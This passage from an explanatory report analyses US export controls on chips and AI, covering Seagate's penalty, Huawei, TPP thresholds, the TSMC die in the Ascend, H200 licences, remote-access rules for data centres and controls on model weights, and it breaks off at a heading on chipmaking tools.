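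Seagate's reading had some basis, since the rule covers an item "produced by" certain equipment, and a head made in Northern Ireland is arguably a different item from a drive assembled in Thailand. But BIS had published its broad view of essential equipment along with the August 2020 rule. An honest misreading is also hard to believe because Seagate kept shipping for eight months after the supplier of the etching machines warned it about the rule in January 2021.

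BIS had done little to clarify the rule's scope while the sales continued. In 2021 Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee criticised it for this and for taking no action against violators. The staff's case against Seagate relied largely on the semiconductors inside the drives, whereas BIS eventually based its case on the factory equipment.

Seagate settled in April 2023, admitted the conduct, and agreed to pay $300 million over five years and undergo several years of audits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also imposed a five-year denial order but suspended it, which gave Seagate a strong reason to comply. The agency's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) puts the fine at more than twice Seagate's estimated net profit on the sales.

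Because of the settlement, no court ruled on BIS's reading, but companies now have to take it into account. A manufacturer that wants to sell to Huawei must find out what technology its toolmakers used to design their machines and get the same information from its component suppliers.

### Huawei's losses and the licences

Huawei's revenue still rose in 2020, to a record 891 billion yuan, as the company drew on its stockpiles. In 2021 revenue fell 29 percent, to 637 billion yuan. Revenue from the consumer business, mostly phones, halved from 483 billion yuan to 243 billion.

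Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and, by industry estimates, about 189 million in 2020 and 35 million in 2021. Part of that fall came from the sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020. But Huawei sold Honor because it could not get enough components, so the sale was largely a result of the American rules.

Huawei's sales to telecoms operators fell by only 7 percent in 2021. A network business needs far fewer chips than a phone business of Huawei's size, so its chip stocks could last longer. The rules did much more damage to Huawei's phone business, although American officials had worried most about the company's role in telecoms networks.

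American licences also reduced the rule's effect on Huawei. Between November 2020 and April 2021, officials approved 113 licences for Huawei's suppliers, worth $61 billion in authorised sales rather than actual shipments. Qualcomm was allowed to sell 4G phone chips, in line with the more lenient policy for older networks, and Huawei used them in expensive phones that lacked 5G. Intel could supply laptop processors. In May 2024, after Huawei released a new laptop with an Intel processor, the Commerce Department revoked some licences, including those of Intel and Qualcomm.

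### A domestic replacement

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new HiSilicon processor, the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found that China's Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) had made the processor on a 7-nanometre process. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number generally means more transistors fit on a chip.) The phone sold well in China and put Huawei back among the leading brands there.

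Huawei's total revenue recovered to 862 billion yuan in 2024 and more than 880 billion in 2025, just short of the 2020 record. The research firm IDC ranked it first in the Chinese phone market for 2025, narrowly ahead of Apple, with about 47 million phones shipped. That is still a small fraction of the number it sold worldwide in 2019.

Huawei has recovered as a company much more fully than its chip designers have returned to the leading edge. In late 2020 Huawei's best phone processor used TSMC's 5-nanometre process, as did Apple's. In December 2025 TechInsights examined the Huawei processor's successor, the Kirin 9030, and found that SMIC's improved process still packed transistors less densely than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Five years after the rule took effect, Huawei had not regained the level of manufacturing technology it lost, while TSMC was starting to produce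 2-nanometre chips. This is strong evidence that the rule cut a leading chip designer off from the most advanced manufacturing, although separate restrictions on chipmaking machines also slowed SMIC's progress.

There is a good case that the rule also helped to finance the replacement. While HiSilicon could use TSMC, it had little commercial reason to give its best designs to SMIC, a less capable manufacturer. Once the rule cut off that option, SMIC gained a large customer that would accept higher costs and work through its manufacturing problems. Huawei also raised its research spending from 142 billion yuan in 2020 to 180 billion in 2024. An American industry group warned in 2023 that Huawei was building its own network of chip plants with about $30 billion in state support.

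The rule probably gave Huawei and SMIC a reason to speed up this effort and spend more on it, but it would go too far to say that the rule created it. China was already subsidising chipmaking heavily, and SMIC was making a simpler Kirin processor by the spring of 2020. The rule could have this effect because China already had a chipmaker capable of improving. China had no comparable maker of hard disk drives. In January 2021, when Seagate was Huawei's only source of the drives, Seagate's staff reported that Huawei was close to stopping a production line for lack of them.

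## AI chips since 2022: the rule and the processors TSMC made for Huawei

The Huawei rules of 2020 applied to one customer. In October 2022, BIS introduced controls that applied to all of China and covered a type of product, the processors that train and run AI models. BIS needed a definition of an advanced AI chip that exporters could apply from a specification sheet. It has since changed both the definition and the rules that depend on it.

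### How BIS measures an AI chip

The October 2022 rule covered chips that met two conditions. Their links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, and their computing power had to reach 4,800 on a scale that BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

Most of what an AI chip does is multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula counts each one as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by the bit length makes its speeds at different lengths comparable.

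Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor from 2022, can do about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the same TPP.

The condition on links left a gap. Nvidia designed a version of the H100 for China, the H800, with similar computing power but slower links, and could sell it there without a licence. BIS came to think that chips like this could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had controlled. In October 2023 it dropped the condition on links and added a new measure, performance density:

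performance density = TPP ÷ die area (in square millimetres)

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. Only dies with the three-dimensional transistors that chipmakers adopted at about 16 nanometres count towards the area used to calculate performance density. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) created two tiers of controlled chip.

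| Rule | Which chips it covers |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Computing power of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second |
| October 2023, upper tier (3A090.a) | TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
| October 2023, lower tier (3A090.b) | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |

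The density measure covers small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. A chip with a quarter of an H100's area and processing power would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would fall in the upper tier. For some less powerful chips, BIS asked only for advance notice of a sale, which let it decide whether to require a licence. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls this the "grey zone".

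### The advanced computing rule

The advanced computing FDP rule applies these thresholds to chips made abroad. A company can work through it in four steps.

1. **The product.** It must be a chip that meets the thresholds, a computer or circuit board that contains one, or certain related technology.
2. **How it was made.** The usual FDP condition on inputs applies, here with 19 codes for the technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip meets it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) considers it extremely challenging to exceed the thresholds without American technology, software and tools.
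3. **Where it is going.** Any destination now counts.
4. **Whether it needs a licence.** This depends on the country, the buyer and, since November 2026, the company that designed the chip.

The third step used to be much narrower. The November 2024 version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, covered chips bound for about 40 countries, or for any company, wherever it operated, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also covered technology that such a company had developed for manufacturing a chip, so it could apply to a Chinese designer's own work.

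In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the FDP rule to the whole world, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but left the text in the regulations until BIS rescinded it in November 2026. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the FDP rule. According to the National Law Review (2026), a foreign-made chip that is subject to the EAR now remains subject to the EAR after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server.

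Suppose a British company designs an AI processor, TSMC makes it, and a Japanese carmaker buys it for use in Japan. In 2024 the EAR did not cover that sale. The processor is now subject to the EAR, but neither the buyer's location nor its ownership triggers a licence requirement.

The licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad dates from November 2023. Some exporters wondered whether it had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* describes 2026 guidance confirming that it still applied. The requirement covers chips sent "for" such a company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says this has always included chips that a Chinese company buys directly or indirectly, even if somebody else receives them.

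### Supercomputers and marked companies

BIS introduced two more FDP rules in October 2022, and both apply regardless of a chip's performance. One, the supercomputer rule, covers any product made with the listed technology if the seller knows it will go into a supercomputer in China or Macau, or help to build or maintain one. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 quadrillion calculations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet.

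The footnote 4 rule applies to parties marked with that footnote on the Entity List, at first mainly organisations with links to Chinese supercomputing. It works almost exactly like the footnote 1 rule for Huawei but adds two codes for encryption technology. In October 2023 BIS applied footnote 4 to two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) then needed a licence to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

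For example, the advanced computing rule does not cover a simple network chip, because the chip falls far below the AI thresholds. A Taiwanese foundry could send it to an ordinary Chinese office-equipment maker without a licence, but would need one if it knew that the chip was for a Chinese supercomputer or that a footnote 4 company was buying it.

### A TSMC die inside a Huawei processor

In autumn 2024, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor that Huawei sells as an alternative to Nvidia's, and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020. It reported the discovery to the US Commerce Department and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a chip designer in Xiamen, China, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in the Ascend.

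Reuters could not establish how the die had reached Huawei (*U.S. Ordered TSMC to Halt Shipments to China of Chips*, 2024). Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Suspends Advanced Chip Orders For China Customers*. TSMC denied wrongdoing.

In November 2024, before it had established all the facts about the processors TSMC made for Huawei, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI and graphics chips of 7 nanometres or better to Chinese customers. It used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a new regulation. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had used similar letters in 2022 to restrict Nvidia and AMD before it published the general rules. In January 2025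 the bureau put Sophgo on the Entity List.

Analysts estimate the number of matching dies at nearly 3 million, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025). There would be fewer finished processors, because Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two dies. The same report, based on Reuters, says TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. The usual ceiling is twice the value of the unauthorised sales, so a penalty of that size would imply the dies were worth at least $500 million, or about $170 each if there were 3 million. That is a believable price for a large 7-nanometre die, so the two figures are consistent, but neither is an official finding.

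The strength of the case against TSMC depends partly on which rule the government uses. The footnote 1 rule covers the dies only if TSMC knew, in the EAR's broad sense, that Huawei was involved. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* says that a foundry cannot tell from a design who originally developed it, but argues that TSMC should have been suspicious when a little-known company with ties to bitcoin mining ordered a die with tens of billions of transistors.

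The advanced computing rule may be easier to apply because TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese. If the die exceeded the thresholds, TSMC needed a licence to send it to any customer in China once that rule was in force, whether or not Huawei was behind the order.

Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, called the reports about TSMC and Huawei "a huge concern" at his nomination hearing in February 2025, according to Claims Journal (2025). BIS has not announced a penalty against TSMC since then. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) lists several large settlements between July 2025 and early December 2026, but none with TSMC. When BIS fined the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million in February 2026, it called the penalty the second-highest in its history, so Seagate's $300 million penalty remained the largest. BIS has not said whether the TSMC investigation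 is still open.

It has continued to enforce the FDP rules against other foreign companies. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for selling Huawei about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and car software without a licence. Bosch had reported the violations itself, and its penalty was half the value of the sales, whereas Applied Materials paid the maximum.

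### What a foundry must presume

Whether the advanced computing rule covers a chip depends on its performance, which the foundry that makes it may not know. A contract may forbid the foundry to study the customer's design, and even an engineer who can read the design file may struggle to work out how fast the finished product will be. Another company may also do the packaging, which combines dies and memory into a finished processor.

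BIS had tried to deal with this in October 2023 by requiring foundries to investigate before shipping any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (stacked memory that feeds data to the processor quickly). By January 2025 BIS had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the thresholds too, and that some customers were misstating what their chips could do. It decided to rely on facts that are easier to check: the manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows, and the number of transistors, which it can confirm with the packaging company.

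Under the January 2025 rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made on a process of about 16 nanometres or below, even a phone processor, is an upper-tier AI chip. A company can overcome this presumption in three ways, one of which BIS restricted in November 2026.

| Way to overcome the presumption | January 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | BIS has reviewed the designer and put it on a public list | Still available |
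| Authorised designer | The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, has no Chinese parent, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS | Still available |
| Attestation | The foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors | No longer available if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, about 40 other countries, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |

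Authorised status is temporary. Designers had until April 2026 to apply for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that, only designers that have applied will keep the status, and only for 180 days.

The November rule also added a licence requirement that depends only on who designed the chip. A foundry that makes an upper-tier chip for a company that is neither approved nor authorised needs a licence to ship it anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight points out that this affects Israel, whose companies cannot qualify as authorised. An Israeli designer without approval can no longer get its own AI processors from TSMC unless somebody obtains a licence.

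The change affected Chinese chip designers within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* reports that TSMC halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had a licence. Chinese customers can generally still order chips on 28- and 40-nanometre processes if the chips do not use high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Some Chinese AI chip designers used TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the day the rule took effect. The list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no company from mainland China.

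The rule also affects chips that have little to do with data centres. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. According to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, TSMC and Samsung told consumer electronics customers that they were suspending some shipments. An industry insider expected the US government to license the phone chips, but with delays. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites reports that TSMC was also holding shipments for some non-Chinese designers while it checked their status.

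BIS accepted a less precise rule to make evasion harder. That tradeoff is reasonable for large chips, given how the dies reached Huawei. It is harder to defend for a phone processor whose transistors TSMC can count itself, though fast licensing would remove much of that objection.

### Using an Ascend chip

After targeting the companies that make chips for Huawei, BIS issued guidance on 13 May 2025 about the companies that use them. Its announcement at first said that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, but BIS soon dropped that wording. The guidance itself says that using the chips "risks violating" the EAR.

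The warning rests on a general prohibition in the EAR, which bars anyone from buying, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that an earlier transaction involving it broke the rules. BIS assumes that an Ascend chip probably depends on American software or machines and is therefore subject to the EAR. If someone made the chip or delivered it to Huawei without the necessary licence, a data centre operator in a third country who runs it knowing this could be liable, even without ever having dealt with an American company.

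BIS advised companies to confirm with their supplier, before using such a chip, that every necessary licence was in place. The discovery of the TSMC die gave companies good reason to doubt that the licences were in place. The guidance also covers other advanced chips that Chinese companies design or make. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists the possible penalties, which include prison, fines and the loss of export privileges.

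China's commerce ministry accused the United States of undermining the trade talks that the two governments had just held in Geneva. On 21 May it warned that anyone who carried out the American measures, or helped carry them out, might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A multinational with a data centre in China could therefore be penalised by the United States for using Ascend chips or by China for refusing to use them.

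The guidance probably matters most outside China. A Chinese company with no American business has little to fear from BIS and few alternatives to domestic chips, but a cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf that also wants to buy from Nvidia has much more to lose.

### Licences for the H200

BIS can license exports to China of chips that fall under American jurisdiction. Until the end of 2025, it reviewed applications to send upper-tier chips there with a presumption of denial. On 8 December that year, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government.

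The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It did not change the thresholds or the FDP rule, so an exporter still needs a licence to send an H200 to China. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the threshold. But BIS now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X, at 20,919, is just under the TPP limit. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is well over it.

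An applicant must also meet several conditions:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half of those to American customers.
- The buyer screens its own customers, prevents unauthorised remote access and does not put the chips to military use.
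- An independent laboratory in the United States tests samples from each shipment before export.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so they have to go to the United States before they can go to China. BIS can then control them as ordinary American exports, without the FDP rule. The presumption of denial still applies to direct shipments from Taiwan and to sales to Chinese companies in other countries. A Chinese internet company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Tokyo.

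Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* describes a letter in which John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, objected to the H200 decision. Citing press reports, he said the decision rested partly on the progress of Huawei's AI chips. He argued that this progress came from a chip Huawei had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, and that Huawei's next chip would probably be worse because it would depend on Chinese factories.

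If the estimate of nearly 3 million dies is even roughly right, Moolenaar has a point. Much of Huawei's apparent success under the controls would be due to TSMC, so it would be a poor guide to what China could make alone. That would weaken one argument for selling the H200, but not the commercial case for keeping Chinese customers on American technology.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures in November 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million they had sought. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists approvals for four buyers: 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and together they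 account for 31 percent of the approved chips.

Few of these chips seem to have arrived. By May about ten companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by the time the committee released its figures, according to a company statement in the Hindustan Times article *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

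## Rented computing and model weights: the American rules of 2025 and 2026

The American rules on AI chips apply when someone sells, ships or transfers a chip. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia H100s could often rent time on them in another country, such as Malaysia. The data centre's owner kept the chips, while the customer sent data over the internet and got back results or a trained model.

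BIS had long treated this kind of service as outside its rules. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

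Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review (2026), as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers. Some of the chips were probably smuggled into China, but renting them there was easier and appeared to be legal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November, before the public could comment. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it.

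### The data centre control

The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers that contain them, to some foreign data centres. It applies if the seller knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply.

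Control over chips shipped directly from Taiwan to a Malaysian data centre depends on the worldwide scope of the advanced computing FDP rule. A company that builds the chips into a foreign-made server cannot use the de minimis rule to avoid the control.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore exceeds the threshold with 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. The National Law Review estimates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s are enough, or five racks of 72 chips each. The number of chips needed will keep falling as chips improve, unless BIS raises the threshold.

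TPP measures how fast the chips can work, and the threshold does not depend on how long a customer rents them. A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s for three years and stay below the threshold, but renting 758 for a week would exceed it.

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", separate sites that share workloads as a single pool, even if they are linked only digitally. The wording also suggests that BIS adds up the capacity rented to all restricted customers. If so, a data centre that rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another is over the threshold.

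The chip seller has to find out about the data centre's customers. BIS expects it to obtain details of the data centre's checks on them, including whether anyone in China or another restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

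Computing also counts when someone else uses it for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight quotes BIS as including customers who train models for such a company or provide models to it. A Singaporean developer that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a Chinese bank is a clear case. The literal wording could also cover a European developer that trains a model for its own use and later supplies it to a Chinese customer.

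Commercial recommender systems are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. These only rank, filter or suggest products or content, such as software that chooses the next video on a social media site. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The same chips can do both kinds of work, so an operator relying on the exemption needs to know what its customer is running.

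The control continues to apply after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese customers, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change, even if that company had no part in importing the chips. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the buyer about this requirement.

The data centre control applies to data centres abroad even when American companies run them. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported their chips, so a Chinese company could still rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the control. This gap is odd in a rule about access, although American officials can supervise domestic data centres much more easily than foreign ones.

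Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS did not define "significant volume", but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests that it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP.

### Country requirements and the United Arab Emirates

The November rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers chips more likely to be sent on to China from these countries than from most others, taking into account how well each country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators.

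A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt from the country licence requirement, as long as the supplier files monthly reports listing the parties, products and quantities. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor buying the same servers needs one. Both remain subject to the data centre control if they serve Chinese customers.

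| Destination of the chips | Licence required on account of destination | BIS's usual approach to applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries | Yes | Presumption of denial, but case by case for some chips going to China or Macau, such as the H200 |
| Most other countries that BIS lists for national security or missile concerns | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, except for American-headquartered recipients | Case by case |
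| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for the government and approved companies | Presumption of approval |
| Other countries, such as Germany | No | Not applicable |

The commerce secretary can add countries to the group of five. BIS also threatens governments with import restrictions and tighter controls on their chip supplies if they tolerate evasion.

Holland & Knight calls the licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) new, while A&O Shearman treats it as a continuation of a rule from July 2026. The text of that rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), supports A&O Shearman.

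The AI Diffusion Rule required licences worldwide, but BIS enforced the requirement only for certain country groups, including the one that contained the UAE. The July rule moved the UAE into a more favoured group, which would normally have ended the requirement in practice. But BIS said it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE, except when the recipient and all the users were government agencies or approved companies. When BIS repealed the worldwide requirement in November, it had to write a separate provision for the UAE, although Emirati buyers had already needed licences before then.

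The approved recipients include two AI companies based in the UAE and several with American headquarters. The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. Companies owned by the Emirati government do not automatically share its exemption.

The EAR's controls on particular uses and users, including the data centre control, still apply after approval. An approved Emirati company can import H100s for its own work without a licence, but the supplier needs a licence for the sale if it knows that the company will rent 758 of them to Chinese companies.

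### Whether authority over a chip extends to its use

ECRA gives the government power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. BIS regulates the chip according to how its owner will use it, and has not declared that an hour of computing time is itself an item. Export controls have long worked this way for weapons, and the EAR already restrict many ordinary goods if the exporter knows they are for certain missile programmes. BIS's legal position is therefore fairly strong for a new sale to a data centre.

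Chips already in a data centre are a harder case. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, and the EAR's definition of that term gives this some support because it includes a change of use. But the operator may only have signed a contract with a new customer, while the chip stays in the same rack under the same owner. WilmerHale argues that if BIS is requiring a licence to provide computing capacity as such, it is contradicting its earlier advice and may be exceeding its powers.

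BIS's case is weakest for existing services. A data centre that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese customer since 2025 has not exported anything new or changed how it uses the chips. WilmerHale points out that BIS did not identify which prohibition a licence would lift for such a company. In practice, BIS may not need a prohibition. It warns that operators who continue without a licence will "face future export restrictions", and the United States can refuse to supply a foreign company even if its existing service is lawful.

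Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The Remote Access Security Act would let it restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra power.

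That history makes it harder for BIS to maintain that its authority was always obvious, but it does not prove that BIS lacks authority. Congress can pass a law to remove doubt about an existing power, and a bill stalling in the Senate does not mean that Congress rejected the power.

The 2023 licence requirement covers chips sent "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS says this has always included chips in a data centre where such a company is the only remote user or takes more than half of the total computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement under BIS's reading to report themselves.

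The 2023 requirement, as BIS reads it, depends on the restricted company's share of the data centre, whereas the November control depends on the amount of computing. The two can give different results for a data centre that is buying H100s for itself:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Licence under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule | Licence under the November 2026 rule |
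|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 800 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 500 | No | No |

The National Law Review objects that BIS is in effect making the ban retroactive, because the 2023 rule did not mention rented computing. The objection is persuasive. Nothing in the word "for" implies a cutoff at half the computing power, though it can mean "for the benefit of", which fits a data centre built solely to serve one Chinese customer. BIS had also told the industry for years that providing capacity was not an export. Even in its May 2026 guidance on this same requirement, BIS told legitimate data centre operators that they need not stop using their chips if they were otherwise following the EAR, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

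The courts may not settle any of this soon, since an operator would probably have to defy BIS first and then contest the penalty.

The rule also extends the claim of jurisdiction that Europeans rejected in 1982, when the United States asserted authority over the sale of equipment that foreigners had made with American data. The United States now also claims authority over which customers a Malaysian company may serve with a Taiwanese-made chip it already owns. It has a better argument under the protective principle this time, because BIS cites weapons development and cyberattacks and the threshold exempts small customers. But the control covers all computing above the threshold except recommender systems, including a Chinese carmaker's crash simulations, and the security argument for such broad coverage is much weaker.

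### Controlling the models

A Chinese company that cannot train a powerful model could try to obtain the weights of one that someone else has trained. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control model weights directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created a new list entry for them, 4E091. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless their weights had been published (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025).

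A Chinese company that stayed below the November 2026 threshold could still reach 10^26 operations on rented chips. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so 757 of them running constantly at that speed would take just over two years. Real training runs don't sustain that speed, so they would take longer. Training a smaller model or adapting an existing one would take much less time.

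The AI Diffusion Rule also included an FDP rule for model weights. It could make a model trained abroad subject to the EAR because the developer had used advanced chips under American jurisdiction. If a French laboratory trained a large private model in Paris on Nvidia processors, the weights could fall within American jurisdiction even if no American had worked on the model. This would have extended the FDP test from the processor to the model.

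The rule would also have affected rented computing. A data centre that trains a model for a Chinese customer and hands over the finished weights is transmitting something to the user, so the reasoning of the 2009 opinion no longer protects it.

BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. It announced that decision in May 2025, and in November 2026 it removed the whole framework, including 4E091 and the FDP rule for weights. The National Law Review notes that the rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips a year without a licence, more than twice the new data centre threshold. The comparison is imperfect because the old allowance measured purchases and the new threshold measures access. The current rules cover fewer countries but are stricter for Chinese customers of foreign data centres.

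In June 2026 the government also used letters to require licences for two particular models, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, any developer could have compared its training run with a published threshold. A letter about named models gives other developers no such test, but it lets officials act on what a model can do, regardless of how much computing was used to train it. The repeal of 4E091 does not necessarily end a requirement imposed by letter.

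The effect of any licence requirement for a model depends on what it treats as an export. Sending the weights to a foreign data centre is the simplest case. Giving a foreign engineer in California access to them could be a deemed export, so a requirement can also affect a laboratory's own staff. BIS has traditionally held that letting foreigners use hosted software is not an export if they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology. On that view, a requirement limited to exports of the weights would not affect foreign customers who only type questions into a model on an American server. The government would have to restrict the service itself to cut them off.

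## Chipmaking machines and the dispute with the Netherlands and Japan

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent advanced AI chips can try to have them made in China. The factory would need machines that Chinese suppliers cannot yet match, and many of the best come from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. If the United States stops only its own toolmakers from selling to China, Dutch and Japanese companies can take many of the orders. American officials have therefore spent years persuading the two governments to adopt similar controls. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law that would put Dutch and Japanese machines under American export controls if persuasion failed.

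### The machines and their makers

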